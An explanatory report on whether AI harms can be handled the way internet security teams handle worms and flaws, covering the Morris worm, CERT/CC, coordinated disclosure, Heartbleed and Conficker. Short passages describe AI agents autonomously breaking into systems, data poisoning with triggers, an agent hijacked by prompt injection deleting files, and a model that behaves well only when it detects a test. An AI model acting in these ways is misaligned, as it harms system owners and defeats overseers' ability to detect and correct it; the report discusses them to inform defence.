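# Can incident response modelled on internet security teams manage harms from advanced AI?

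## What does it mean to handle AI harms as security teams handle computer viruses?

Incident response is the organised work of detecting a harmful event after it has begun, containing it, repairing the damage and learning from it. Computer security has relied on it since 1988. Network engineers expect that some attackers will get in and that software will contain mistakes, so they keep teams, lists and procedures ready. Since 2023, some researchers, companies and governments have proposed handling the harms of advanced AI in the same way.

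Most of the vocabulary comes from computer security. A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that someone can exploit to make it do what its owner did not intend, and a patch is a software change that removes the flaw. Malware is software written to do harm, and a virus is malware that spreads by copying itself into other programs. A response team, also called a CERT (computer emergency response team) or CSIRT (computer security incident response team), is a standing group that handles incidents. A coordination centre is a response team that serves many organisations at once, passing reports, fixes and warnings between them. When a new virus appears, someone usually notices it and sends a sample to a response team. The team works out how the virus gets in and warns everyone who runs the flawed program. The program's maker then writes a patch for users to install. Users who don't install it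 can still be infected.

A provider is a company that develops an AI model and offers it to others. Most people use a model on the provider's servers, so the provider can watch for trouble and cut off an account. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, the learned numbers that make it work, and run the model on computers the provider doesn't control. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps using tools such as code, browsers and accounts. A safeguard is a filter, training method or access rule meant to stop a model from giving harmful help or acting harmfully.

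In theory, the routine for handling computer viruses carries over easily to AI. A user or researcher notices a model doing something dangerous and tells a response team. The team warns other providers whose models might do the same, and the model's own provider tightens a safeguard or shuts off the accounts involved.

### From an opinion column to a federal plan

Krishnan and Hebert (2023) made an early and explicit version of the proposal in July 2023, when others were calling for a slowdown in the development of large language models. In *Back to the future*, they asked the US government to set up an AI Lead Rapid Response Team (ALRT) as a federally funded research centre. They modelled it on CERT/CC, the coordination centre that the government had created in the internet's early years at Carnegie Mellon University, where both were deans. ALRT would catalogue AI incidents and advise on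 responses. It would also spread good practice among officials, businesses and consumers, test AI products, and award a voluntary seal of approval.

That list is odd for a rapid response team, because two of the jobs are prevention and the third is diagnosis and advice. The column does not give ALRT the power to switch a system off, or describe what the team would do in the first hour of an emergency. Krishnan and Hebert acknowledged that the threats from AI are "of a different caliber" from those of the early internet, but did not explain what the difference might mean for their model.

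The federal government took up the idea two years later without creating a new team. The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July, has a short section on incident response that adds AI to existing response doctrine. It assigns the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes much of the guidance that American security teams follow, to work with industry to bring AI into those teams' standards, frameworks and equipment, including the "fly-away kits" that responders take to a site. It also calls for changing the federal cybersecurity agency's playbooks so that an agency's head of information security would consult its chief AI officer and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), NIST's unit for testing advanced models. A separate section proposes an AI-ISAC, an information-sharing body through which operators of critical infrastructure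 would exchange warnings about threats to AI security.

Policy researchers mostly liked the plan. LawAI, a legal research group, praised its call for advance planning, and Joe O'Brien of the think tank IAPS hoped it would grow into a "nervous system" for AI threats inside the government. CNAS (2025), a think tank that itself advocates federal incident response, was less enthusiastic, describing the plan as a high-level blueprint that left open how it would be implemented and under what legal authority. Those questions still had no full answer a year after the plan appeared. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which proposes a coordinator between the people who find dangerous behaviour and those who must deal with it, notes that CAISI has no mandate to require reports of AI incidents or to enforce anything about them.

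In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI compared managing the risks of AI to securing the internet. On 28 October the chair of its board, Taylor (2025), announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, would divide an initial $25 billion between health research and "AI resilience". Taylor wrote that the internet had needed a whole cybersecurity ecosystem to protect hospitals, banks and power grids, and that AI now needed a parallel one. Nine days later, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) added that no single policy or company had protected the internet. Software, encryption, standards, monitoring and emergency response teams had not eliminated the risk, it said, but had together "reduced it to a level society could live with". This is a modest standard, and probably the right one for judging the proposal, but it leaves open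 whether society could live with AI's worst failures, however rare.

The Foundation's 2026 programme had moved some way from response teams. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, described it in the essay *Resilience in the age of AI*, which put the grants then being finalised at more than $130 million. The money goes to four areas: defence against engineered pandemics, cybersecurity for organisations that cannot afford much of it, the safety of models themselves, and the effects of AI on young people. The first two include faster response, but no area is devoted to a standing team for AI incidents. The essay's main historical models are fire and electricity. Cities did build fire departments, but Zaremba credits insulated wire, breakers, testing laboratories and codes with making electricity safe, and these are preventive measures. *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* (Heath, 2026)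 reported that Zaremba was drawing on another model at the time, using a memoir of the campaign against smallpox as a guidebook. Resilience is a wider idea than incident response, so support for resilience is not necessarily support for incident response.

For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research what the AI security field should do first. Frameworks and playbooks for responding to AI incidents ranked third for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance. Systems for sharing information about threats and incidents ranked second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. With so few participants, the exact ranks mean little, but the group evidently considered response planning cost-effective and distinct from information sharing. In August 2026, an open letter on OpenAI's website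 called for a collective defence against AI-enabled cyberattacks, with shared playbooks, and proposed measuring progress partly by how quickly defenders contain attacks.

### AI as the target and AI as the source

All of these proposals use the term "AI incidents", which covers two different situations. NIST separated them on 14 May 2026, at a workshop it held to begin carrying out the Action Plan. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), which opened the workshop, divides incidents into those where AI is the "object" and those where AI is the "subject".

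In the first kind, someone attacks an AI system. For example, an attacker might slip corrupted examples into a model's training data so that the finished model misbehaves when triggered, which is called data poisoning. In the second kind, an AI system's use or failure causes harm although nobody has compromised its security. One of NIST's examples is a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions. This kind includes both misuse, where a person uses the system for a harmful purpose, and malfunction, where the system goes wrong by itself. In *The Defender’s Window*, Brockman describes a recent example, the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a collective of AI agents autonomously broke into computer systems.

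Computer security already covers much of the first category because responders can treat an AI model under attack like any other valuable asset on a server. Raunak and Cihon borrowed their definition of this category from an existing government playbook: an event that endangers, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the system or the information on it. Stealing a model violates its confidentiality, and poisoning its training data violates its integrity. Responders know how to handle such violations, and the industry has begun to write down the details. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2026), from a coalition of technology companies, contains sample playbooks for data poisoning and for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read.

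Security teams' procedures don't fit AI perfectly, but adapting them is much easier than inventing new ones. Robert Saul, who manages the customer incident response team at Amazon's cloud business, wrote in an abstract for the workshop, published by NIST (2026), that the standard cycle of preparing, detecting, containing and reviewing is proven, but that every phase needs rethinking when the asset under attack is a model or an agent.

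In the case of the chatbot and the delusions, the user has an account and is entitled to use it. No one has stolen anything or altered a file, and the service is running normally, so by the security definition there has been no incident. An alarm built to catch intruders would not go off, there is no attacker to lock out, and restoring the system from a clean backup would bring back the same chatbot. Someone first has to decide that harm is occurring, which takes a psychologist more than a network engineer. For a model that helps with a biological weapon, it would take a virologist. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, drew a similar line for NIST's main response guide. The working definition covers an AI system that is the victim of an attack, but not one that writes more convincing scam emails for an attacker.

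*AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) presents an analysis of 169 AI incidents from 1988 to 2021, 95% of which involved no attacker. The analysis covers only incidents reported in public media, where a thwarted data theft may never appear, and it ends before ChatGPT and capable agents, so the figure is weak evidence about the current mix of incidents. But it suggests that for three decades the typical public AI failure was one that security teams had no particular reason to handle. Good records of such failures are also hard to assemble. One reason is that data about a product's malfunctions can support a lawsuit over it as well as improve its safety, according to slides that NIST posted after the workshop from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases.

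A single incident can fall into both categories. If an attacker uses prompt injection to take over a company's agent, and the agent then deletes a customer's files, the AI is first a target and then a source of harm. A security team would recognise the first part. NIST plans separate guidance for each category, so somebody will have to decide who is in charge when an incident moves from one to the other.

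### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, brought a second distinction to the workshop. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes the three activities in its title by purpose, timing and direction, though people often speak of them as one.

| Activity | What it is for | When it happens | Who talks to whom |
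|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Learning from one another and preventing harm | Continuously | Developers, researchers, governments and civil society, in all directions |
| Incident reporting | Keeping an authority aware of what is going wrong | After an incident, within a set time | Usually a company to a government body |
| Incident response | Containing the harm and repairing the damage | As soon as someone identifies the incident | Internal teams and affected parties, back and forth |

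Suppose a company sells an AI agent that manages stock for pharmacies, and an update causes some copies of the agent to cancel insulin orders. The company notices the pattern on a Friday evening, warns other developers through an information-sharing body, and files a full report with the regulator well before the legal deadline. The information-sharing and reporting systems have both worked as intended, but the agents keep cancelling orders until Monday. They run under the pharmacies' own accounts, the company can't pause them remotely, and no one has a list of whom to call at the pharmacies over a weekend.

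The missing pieces were fairly mundane: a way to stop the agents, a person with the authority to use it, and a plan for getting insulin to patients in the meantime. When a model runs on its provider's own servers, the provider has a simpler option, which is to revoke or restrict access. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that companies have already done this in minor incidents. It also suggests vetting outside experts beforehand, so that a company in trouble can call on them at once.

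The Frontier Model Forum warned governments not to assume that a duty to report incidents can replace the ability to respond to them. Its members would have to obey any such duty, so they have an interest in keeping its requirements light. The warning is still correct, and it implies that the companies need that ability too, since they would have to respond to most AI incidents.

### Why respond, and what if there is no time?

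The best argument for the proposal is that developers cannot foresee and prevent every failure. A general-purpose model will meet requests, tools and users that no tester thought of, and even a very low failure rate produces many failures across a billion users. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, says that advanced AI should be expected to cause some incidents "even when safeguards are in place". The 2025 edition organised safety research around assessing risks, building safe systems and controlling them after release. The 2026 edition adds a fourth area, societal resilience, which includes incident response, because the growth in misuse and malfunction had shown that prevention alone was not enough. Without a plan for the failures that still occur, a society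 would have to improvise its response.

Bengio and colleagues also write that many recent incidents were preventable with known methods, which developers had too little incentive to use. This arguably weakens the premise a little, because those incidents came more from a lack of will than a lack of foresight. The argument still holds, though, since a response team has to deal with neglected flaws as well as unknown ones.

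The best argument for doubt is about time. Response can only work inside the response window, the interval between the first detectable sign of an incident and harm that nobody can undo. Write $W$ for the length of that window. The team needs some time $t_n$ to notice the sign, $t_d$ to decide what to do and $t_c$ to contain the incident, and it succeeds only if

$$t_n + t_d + t_c < W.$$

A team that needs a day in total to respond can deal with a fault whose damage builds up over a month, but it can only record what happened if the damage is done in an hour. Practice and automation shorten the response time, but AI may shorten the time to damage faster. A security commentator in Security Magazine argued that an AI attacker can probe, adapt and try several routes at once without waiting for a human operator, and that human-led security operations working through queues of alerts cannot keep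 up.

For some failures, $W$ may be close to zero from the start. Once a provider has released a model's weights, it can't recall them, whatever anyone later discovers about the model. And an AI system that behaves well whenever it detects a test might give no visible sign before it does something irreversible, which would leave responders no window in which to act.

The doubt also applies to learning, because a response system improves by going through incidents and so depends on the early ones being survivable. Bengio and colleagues observe that resilience improves with repetition and that AI may offer few chances to repeat, so they want the practice to happen now, on smaller harms. OpenAI acknowledged the same difficulty in the post that used cybersecurity as a model, writing that typical regulation should not be expected to do much if superintelligence develops at a speed humanity has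 not seen before. It still called a resilience ecosystem essential in that scenario, but did not explain how emergency response teams would keep pace.

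## How does incident response on the internet work?

On the evening of 2 November 1988, a program began copying itself across the internet, which was then a research network of about 60,000 computers. Its author, a Cornell graduate student named Robert Morris, had meant it as a harmless experiment. The program was a worm, a kind of malware that spreads over a network without a user opening or running anything. It got into machines by exploiting a debugging feature in sendmail, a common mail program, and a flaw in fingerd, a program for looking up other users. It also guessed passwords and used a feature that let computers on a local network log in to one another without a password.

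The worm kept copying itself until the machines had little capacity left for anything else, and by the next morning it had disrupted most of the country's major research centres. It did not delete or alter files, but computer experts told GAO (1989), the auditing office of the US Congress, that a few changes to the program would have let it erase them, or alter them unnoticed for weeks.

Nobody was responsible for counting the computers the worm infected, and the usual figure of 6,000 is unreliable. GAO traced it to an estimate that the worm had infected 10% of the machines at MIT. Somebody then applied that percentage to the whole internet, although other sites had different proportions of vulnerable machines. A Harvard researcher who asked users over the network put the number between 1,000 and 3,000. The same researcher estimated the cost at between $100,000 and $10 million, but two government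 laboratories alone reported losses of $172,500, so the bottom of that range was too low.

University programmers analyzed the worm quickly. By Thursday they had identified both software flaws, and late that night a group at Berkeley posted patches. Distributing the patches was harder. Users who spotted the worm didn't know whom to tell, and many sites had disconnected from the internet to protect themselves, which also cut them off from news of the fixes. Administrators used telephones and fax machines instead. A warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT, three miles away, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine.

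People who did receive a message had to decide whether to believe it. *Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke, 2020), a history that draws on interviews with early responders, describes programmers wondering whether a patch was really another virus, and whether the person on the phone was really from MIT. Los Alamos National Laboratory received conflicting fixes and had no UNIX expert on site to choose between them. Most sites had recovered by Friday evening because many of the people involved already knew one another.

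The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which sponsored the internet, did not want to rely on an improvised response again. Two of its computer scientists had spent the emergency checking and passing on fixes, and within days they wrote a memo recommending a permanent team. DARPA founded the Computer Emergency Response Team on 14 November, twelve days after the worm appeared, and put its coordination centre, CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University.

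CERT/CC began mainly as a referral service. Slayton and Clarke report that after its first week of taking calls it had four part-time staff, some with no background in security, who took down details and passed them to people with the right knowledge. By mid-1989 GAO counted five people at the centre and more than 100 outside specialists on call. DARPA (1988) had said in its announcement that no single organisation could keep enough expertise in house for so many kinds of computer. CERT/CC could make recommendations but had no authority to enforce them. GAO thought the internet needed more than this and asked for an interagency group to set security policy for the whole network.

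### From one team to 837

The Department of Energy, NASA and the armed forces soon had their own teams, which had trouble working together. In October 1989 a worm called WANK (Worms Against Nuclear Killers) spread through DECnet, a separate network. Scientists at different sites analysed it independently and made small errors, so they didn't realise they were all looking at the same worm. According to FIRST's own account of its origins, differences in language, time zones and standards also made it harder to work together.

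CERT/CC and ten other teams founded the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) in 1990 under another name. Nine of the first eleven members were US government agencies. To join, a team needed a nomination from a member and the approval of two-thirds of the steering committee. It also had to state whom it served, how to reach it and how it secured its communications. Personal connections still mattered. Germany's academic team was admitted after a CERT/CC manager, who had met one of the team's founders at a conference, vouched for it.

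By 1996 companies were the largest group in FIRST, making up 39% of its 59 members. A FIRST task force worried that they would be slow to cooperate because they competed or had promised their clients secrecy. Slayton and Clarke found that this worry seems to have faded. Several early responders later moved from universities and government into private firms, which probably helped. SecurityBrief Asia reports that FIRST now has more than 837 member teams across 115 countries. William Scherlis, one of the two DARPA scientists, considers the spread of separate teams a success because "nobody would trust" a single team enough.

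### One flaw, from discovery to patch

Worms are rare, and most of the system's daily work is on flaws that nobody has exploited yet. Suppose a researcher discovers a flaw in a small web server that a dozen companies build into their home routers, and the flaw lets anyone on the internet take over the routers. Under coordinated disclosure, she tells the makers before the public, on an agreed timetable.

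A researcher who finds a flaw starts by reporting it privately. The most useful part of the report is a proof of concept, a minimal demonstration that triggers the flaw. The current official advice is in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote with the National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British teams. It recommends that companies publish instructions for reporting flaws, answer reports within a few working days, and promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith, because companies have threatened such researchers before.

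If a flaw affects only one company's product, the researcher and the company can handle it themselves. She will probably want a coordination centre such as CERT/CC if a dozen companies are involved, because she won't know whom to contact at each one and they all need to be ready on the same day. CERT/CC first tries to verify her report, and may turn it down if the flaw is minor or the centre is short of staff. If it accepts the report, it contacts the company that makes the web server, helps to develop and test a patch, and alerts the router companies that need to include it. By the time its director spoke to Communications of the ACM, CERT/CC had built secure channels to about 800 software developers.

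Meanwhile everyone who knows about the flaw keeps quiet, an arrangement known as an embargo. The normal limit is 45 days from CERT/CC's first attempt to contact the maker, after which it publishes whether or not a patch exists. CERT/CC announced this rule in October 2000 (Menke, 2000, *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days*). CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* explains the limit. A shorter deadline would not produce faster patches, because 45 days is already tough for a large company. With no deadline, frustrated researchers tend to publish on their own to pressure the maker into acting, and their disclosures often include working attack code. CERT/CC will publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the repair means changing a technical standard.

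An embargo only helps while attackers don't know about the flaw. CISA and its partners warn that attackers may find the flaw independently, and that embargoes with many participants are more likely to leak. Leaks are a particular problem because the flaws that affect the most companies are the ones that most need coordination. AI has made independent discovery more likely. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data-transfer program with many billions of installations. His *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) describes getting duplicate reports because several people run the same AI tools on the same code.

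Before publication, the flaw gets an identifier, such as CVE-2026 followed by a serial number. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public list that the nonprofit MITRE runs under a contract with CISA. Many large makers are allowed to number flaws in their own products, and CERT/CC numbers most of the others it handles. A router company, a journalist and a hospital's scanning software can all use the number to identify the same flaw.

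The flaw also gets a severity score from 0 to 10, under a scheme that FIRST maintains, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Version 3.1, the last to use an explicit formula, adds a term $E$ for how easy the attack is to a term $M$ for how much damage it does. For a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable system,

$$E = 8.22 \, v\,k\,p\,u, \qquad M = 6.42\,[1-(1-c)(1-i)(1-a)],$$

and the score is $E + M$, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. The factors in $E$ stand for how close the attacker must get ($v$), how complex the attack is ($k$), what privileges it requires ($p$) and whether a user has to be tricked ($u$). The letters $c$, $i$ and $a$ stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each is 0, 0.22 or 0.56. The router flaw is the worst case on every count. That makes $E$ about 3.9 and $M$ about 5.9, for a score of 9.8.

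If $c$, $i$ and $a$ are all zero, the rules set the score to zero, however easy the flaw is to trigger. Version 4.0 replaced the formula with a table based on expert comparisons but kept this rule. The chatbot in NIST's example, which encourages a user's delusions, would score zero.

A week or two before the agreed publication date, CERT/CC shows a draft of its advisory to the researcher and the makers. On that date, they all publish, telling users what is wrong and how to get the patch. If a maker disputes the assessment, CERT/CC also posts the maker's statement. A record of the vulnerability goes onto the CVE list and then into the National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs.

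When a flaw is made public, attackers also learn where to look. In October 1988 Berkeley sent out a patch for a flaw in a file-transfer program. Over the next two months intruders used the flaw to enter several sites, apparently by trying machine after machine until they found unpatched ones. The research organisation Mitre had patched many of its computers but missed the one they got into. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had patched its Berkeley machines but was still waiting for another maker's patch for the rest.

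Few organisations can install every patch at once, and severity scores are a poor guide to which flaws attackers will use. So since 2021 CISA has kept a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. CISA lists a flaw only if it has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence that attackers have used it, and a clear remedy exists. When CISA started the catalogue, it also ordered federal civilian agencies to fix the listed flaws by set dates.

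### The antivirus loop

Antivirus companies work separately from all this, and much faster. A customer's software flags a suspicious file and sends the company a copy, or a rival company passes one on. An analyst, or more often an automated system, runs the file on an isolated machine and records what it does. From this the company produces a signature, a pattern that identifies the malware and ideally nothing else, and tests it on a large collection of harmless files. Every customer's computer then downloads the signature automatically and blocks the file from then on. The whole process can take only hours.

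Unlike a patch, a signature leaves the underlying flaw in place. It recognises only one piece of malware, so an attacker can often evade it by altering the program a little. CERT/CC's director told Communications of the ACM that tens of thousands of virus variations were appearing every day, and that his team and its government partners had built tools to analyse them automatically.

The loop can keep up partly because nobody has to install anything. In 1988 installation was the slow step. Berkeley had fixes for both software flaws the worm exploited within two days, yet almost a month later some sites had still not reconnected to the internet. GAO reported several reasons. Many system managers did the job part-time, alongside their own research, and some feared that an update would introduce new errors. Some sites did not know who their system managers were. Computer makers also had trouble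 distributing patches. One needed about a dozen versions of each patch for its different machines, could not identify all its customers, and said sending a patch to thousands of users could cost millions of dollars.

Automatic updating removed the system manager from the process, and browser and operating system makers later adopted it for patches too. But customers have to let a company change their computers without asking, and a mistake spreads as fast as a fix. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

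### Inside the organisation under attack

Patches and signatures mainly protect people whom an attack has not yet reached. An organisation that already has an intruder needs a routine of its own, and the standard description of one is a NIST guide, SP 800-61, which according to Nelson grew out of a publication of 1991. The 2012 edition arranged the work in a circle of four phases:

1. Preparation. A hospital that fears ransomware, which locks up files until the victim pays, makes backups and decides who may disconnect a server.
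2. Detection and analysis. Staff notice that files won't open, confirm an attack and work out which machines it has reached.
3. Containment, eradication and recovery. They isolate those machines, remove the malware, close the hole it came through and restore the files. If they restore the files before closing the hole, the attacker can simply come back.
4. Post-incident activity. They review what went wrong and use the lessons to prepare for the next attack.

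The April 2025 revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), replaced this circle with a model of six functions. It explains that the circle suited a time when incidents were relatively rare, narrow in scope and usually over within a day or two. Incidents are now frequent and recovery often takes weeks or months, so an organisation that waits until the end to draw lessons will learn them too late. In the new model, govern, identify and protect are ongoing preparation, while detect, respond and recover deal with the incident itself. Lessons from any function feed back into all six as soon as someone learns them.

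Nelson and colleagues also dropped the detailed technical instructions, because these now change too often for one document to keep up. They focus more on who does what. A specialist team used to handle almost all of the response, but executives, lawyers, press officers and outside contractors are now involved too. The organisation's policy should specify in advance who has the authority to shut a system down. Contracts should do the same for service providers, which can often spot an attack before any single customer does because they see events across all their customers.

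The guide takes its definition of an incident from federal law. This definition is broader than the one NIST used for attacks on AI systems at its 2026 workshop, because it also covers violations of law, security policies and acceptable use policies. Read literally, it would include a customer breaking a provider's terms by using a chatbot to write scam emails, though the rest of the guide is plainly about intruders.

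### What the system depends on

Incident response on the internet works because five conditions usually hold: someone can reproduce the flaw, the product has an identifiable maker, the maker can distribute a fix, everyone uses the same name for the problem, and rival firms trust one another enough to share what they know. Any of these conditions can fail, and in 2026 AI made several of them harder to meet.

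A coordination centre reproduces a flaw to confirm that a report is true, and a maker does the same to check that its patch works. This is fairly easy with ordinary software, because the same input under the same conditions usually produces the same failure. It still takes skilled people time, and AI has made reports much easier to write than to check. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reported that 54 of 55 CVE entries from a single source were AI inventions. These still reached the US government's official database, and one had the maximum severity score of 10. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) described how Google stopped accepting reports of flaws to one of its reward programmes that October, after invalid AI-generated submissions overwhelmed its reviewers. Better reports don't entirely solve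 the problem. Stenberg found that the reports curl receives had become mostly accurate by the autumn, but each still took hours or days to assess.

An identifiable maker matters because someone must be able to change the product. When a maker doesn't answer, CERT/CC can publish an advisory and warn the companies that build on the maker's code, but it can't repair the code. Owners of affected routers then have to protect themselves or throw the routers away.

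The fix has to work and then reach users. AI has greatly increased the number of fixes. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* reports that Microsoft's monthly total rose from 79 in March 2026 to 966 in September, with the sharp increase starting around the time Microsoft began using Anthropic's Mythos model to find flaws. The article also describes a test by the security company 1Password in which 49.3% of AI-written patches left at least one way to exploit the flaw. Working patches still have to be installed, and many organisations test them first in case they break something.

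Responders to the WANK worm lost time because they lacked a shared name. The CVE programme now provides shared names, but it depends on a single funder, the US government. In April 2025 its federal contract came close to lapsing before CISA extended it by 11 months, as The Record reported at the time. CISA and MITRE have since renegotiated the contract, and Brumfield, in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*, found that the programme now appears to have a protected line in the agency's budget. The programme's workload is also growing. FIRST (2026) forecast about 59,000 new entries for the year, with an upper estimate near 118,000.

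Trust may be the hardest of the five to build on purpose. An embargo among a dozen competitors holds only if none of them tells its own customers early or uses the news against the others, and CERT/CC can't compel anyone to keep it. The researcher who reported the flaw can also publish at any time. In August 2026 the US government was promoting Gold Eagle, an AI-powered clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. The experts quoted in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought its promises were overblown, but saw some use in it for deciding what to patch first. Fox (2026), writing for the software company Red Hat, argued in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that disclosure still needs people who trust one another, however fast AI finds flaws. Software can speed up the sorting and routing of reports, but a company that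 gets one still has to decide whether to believe the sender and keep the secret. The early responders built this trust slowly, largely by meeting in person, and six years after its founding FIRST had only 59 members.

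## How much did incident response achieve for the internet?

Nobody can measure the overall effect of incident response, because there is no internet without response teams to compare ours with. Researchers have measured parts of the system, with very uneven results. Publishing flaws seems to make companies write patches faster. Getting those patches installed has been slower, and efforts to clean up already infected computers mostly failed.

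### Getting makers to write patches

A company that learns of a flaw in its product has a reason to delay fixing it, because patches cost money and customers don't complain about a flaw they have never heard of. Publishing the flaw ought to speed up the repair. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) tested this in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, using records from CERT/CC and from SecurityFocus, a website that published flaws. They estimated that a company that had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to release one at any given moment once the flaw was published.

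If a company has a 1% chance each day of releasing a patch, for example, its customers will wait 100 days on average. If the chance rises to 2.5%, the average wait falls to 40 days. Companies also released patches faster for severe flaws, and more slowly for flaws that CERT/CC had not disclosed.

CERT/CC's own contribution is harder to measure because flaws weren't assigned to it at random. It turns down minor reports, so the flaws it handles differ from the rest. Companies may respond because they trust the centre or because they know it will publish after 45 days. Krishnan, whose university houses CERT/CC, later co-wrote the 2023 column that proposed a similar team for AI, so he had some evidence for the approach. But the study measured only how fast companies released patches, not how many users installed them or whether attackers did less harm.

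### Getting users to install them

The best evidence on patch installation comes from Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the free software that much of the web uses to encrypt connections. Anyone could send a vulnerable server a short message, claim it was longer, and get back up to 64 kilobytes of the server's memory. That could include passwords or the private key a site uses to prove its identity.

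A Google employee found the flaw on 21 March 2014, and a security firm found it independently twelve days later. When the OpenSSL team learned that two groups had found it, they decided to release a patch, and did so on 7 April. Ubuntu, Cisco and several other vendors learned of the flaw only when it became public, so they had no patches ready for their own users.

Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues (2014), in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, scanned the web over the following weeks. They estimated that the flaw had affected between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular. Within a day, only five of the top 100 sites were still vulnerable. Attackers moved about as quickly, and the first attack on the networks the researchers were watching came 21 and a half hours after the announcement. A scan at about that time still found Yahoo and several other prominent sites vulnerable,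 and the researchers thought attackers had probably tried popular sites earlier. Of the encrypted sites in the top million, 11% remained vulnerable after two days. Progress nearly stopped after two weeks, and 3% still had the flaw nearly two months after the announcement, despite worldwide publicity.

The researchers then ran a controlled experiment, which is rare in this field. They looked up contacts for the computers that were still vulnerable, leaving out devices that owners probably couldn't patch, and randomly split the contacts into two groups. They emailed each group a list of its vulnerable machines, the first on 28 April and the second on 7 May. Just before the second mailing, 39.5% of the first group had begun patching, against 26.8% of the second, a relative difference of 47%.

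This is a large effect for one email, though a contact counted as having patched if it fixed just one machine on its list. The comparison also ended when the second group got its email, and both groups then levelled off at about 57%, so the experiment can't show whether notification led to more repairs overall or only to earlier ones.

All seventeen recipients who answered a survey had already known about Heartbleed and acted on it. Their most common explanations for the machines that were still vulnerable were that they had missed them or did not control them directly. If these recipients were typical, the useful part of the email was its list of vulnerable machines, and another general warning would have done little. The senders were university researchers, who asked afterwards what role teams such as CERT/CC should play in such mailings. The experiment therefore supports a technique that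 response teams could use, but it is not evidence of what those teams had achieved.

Installing the patch was not enough either, because a site whose private key might have leaked also needed a new key and a new certificate, the file browsers use to verify a site's identity. Of the sites still vulnerable after two days, only 10% replaced their certificates within the next month. Of the sites that did, 14% kept the old key, which made the replacement useless.

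### Conficker, contained but not removed

Conficker was a worm that appeared in November 2008, a month after Microsoft had patched the flaw it used. One security firm estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January. The worm joined infected computers into a botnet, a network that an attacker can command remotely. Each day the infected computers generated a new list of 250 internet addresses and tried to contact them for instructions. Defenders had to block all 250 every day, because the worm's author needed to register only one to send instructions.

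Microsoft, antivirus companies, academic researchers and the organisations that administer internet addresses formed the Conficker Working Group. They worked out which addresses the Conficker worm would generate, and registered or blocked them before its author could register them. In February 2009 the author released a version that would generate 50,000 addresses a day from 1 April, spread across more than 100 countries. The group had less than three weeks to get those countries' registries to cooperate, and largely succeeded.

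The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the Department of Homeland Security, draws on interviews with 15 members of the working group. Nearly all of them thought the working group had succeeded in keeping the worm's author from controlling the botnet. They thought their biggest failure was that millions of computers remained infected.

The members were judging their own work, and the blocking was less complete than this suggests. The worm's author still updated nearly a million computers to a new version. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that the author began using these computers in April 2009 to sell their owners fake antivirus software at $50 to $100 a copy, and that close to a million people bought it. Still, a botnet of millions of computers could have done far worse, for example by attacking the internet's infrastructure.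 Nobody knows whether the worm's author ever meant to do that, so nobody can say how much damage the group prevented.

The group had no official sponsor. Twenty years after the Morris worm, volunteers again had to organise the defence, and they alerted the US government through personal contacts. Route Fifty (2011) reported that one person interviewed for the study described the government's part as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge". The group passed information to the government and got little back.

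The group pointed many of the blocked addresses at its own servers, which infected computers kept contacting. Asghari and colleagues used records of these connections to track the clean-up in 62 countries from February 2009 to September 2014. The attackers had abandoned the botnet early, so a fall in the number of infected computers meant that people were cleaning or replacing their machines.

Germany, Japan, Australia and a few other countries had set up national campaigns, in which internet providers told customers about infections and helped to remove them. If the campaigns worked, infections should have fallen faster in those countries. Asghari and colleagues found no sign of this. The difference between the two sets of countries was well within what chance would produce ($p = 0.54$). After its peak, the number of infected computers in a typical country shrank by a steady 0.9% a week.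 Over a year that makes

$$1 - e^{-0.009 \times 52} \approx 0.37,$$

a decline of 37%, so it took about a year and a half for the number to halve. Nearly a million computers were still infected after six years.

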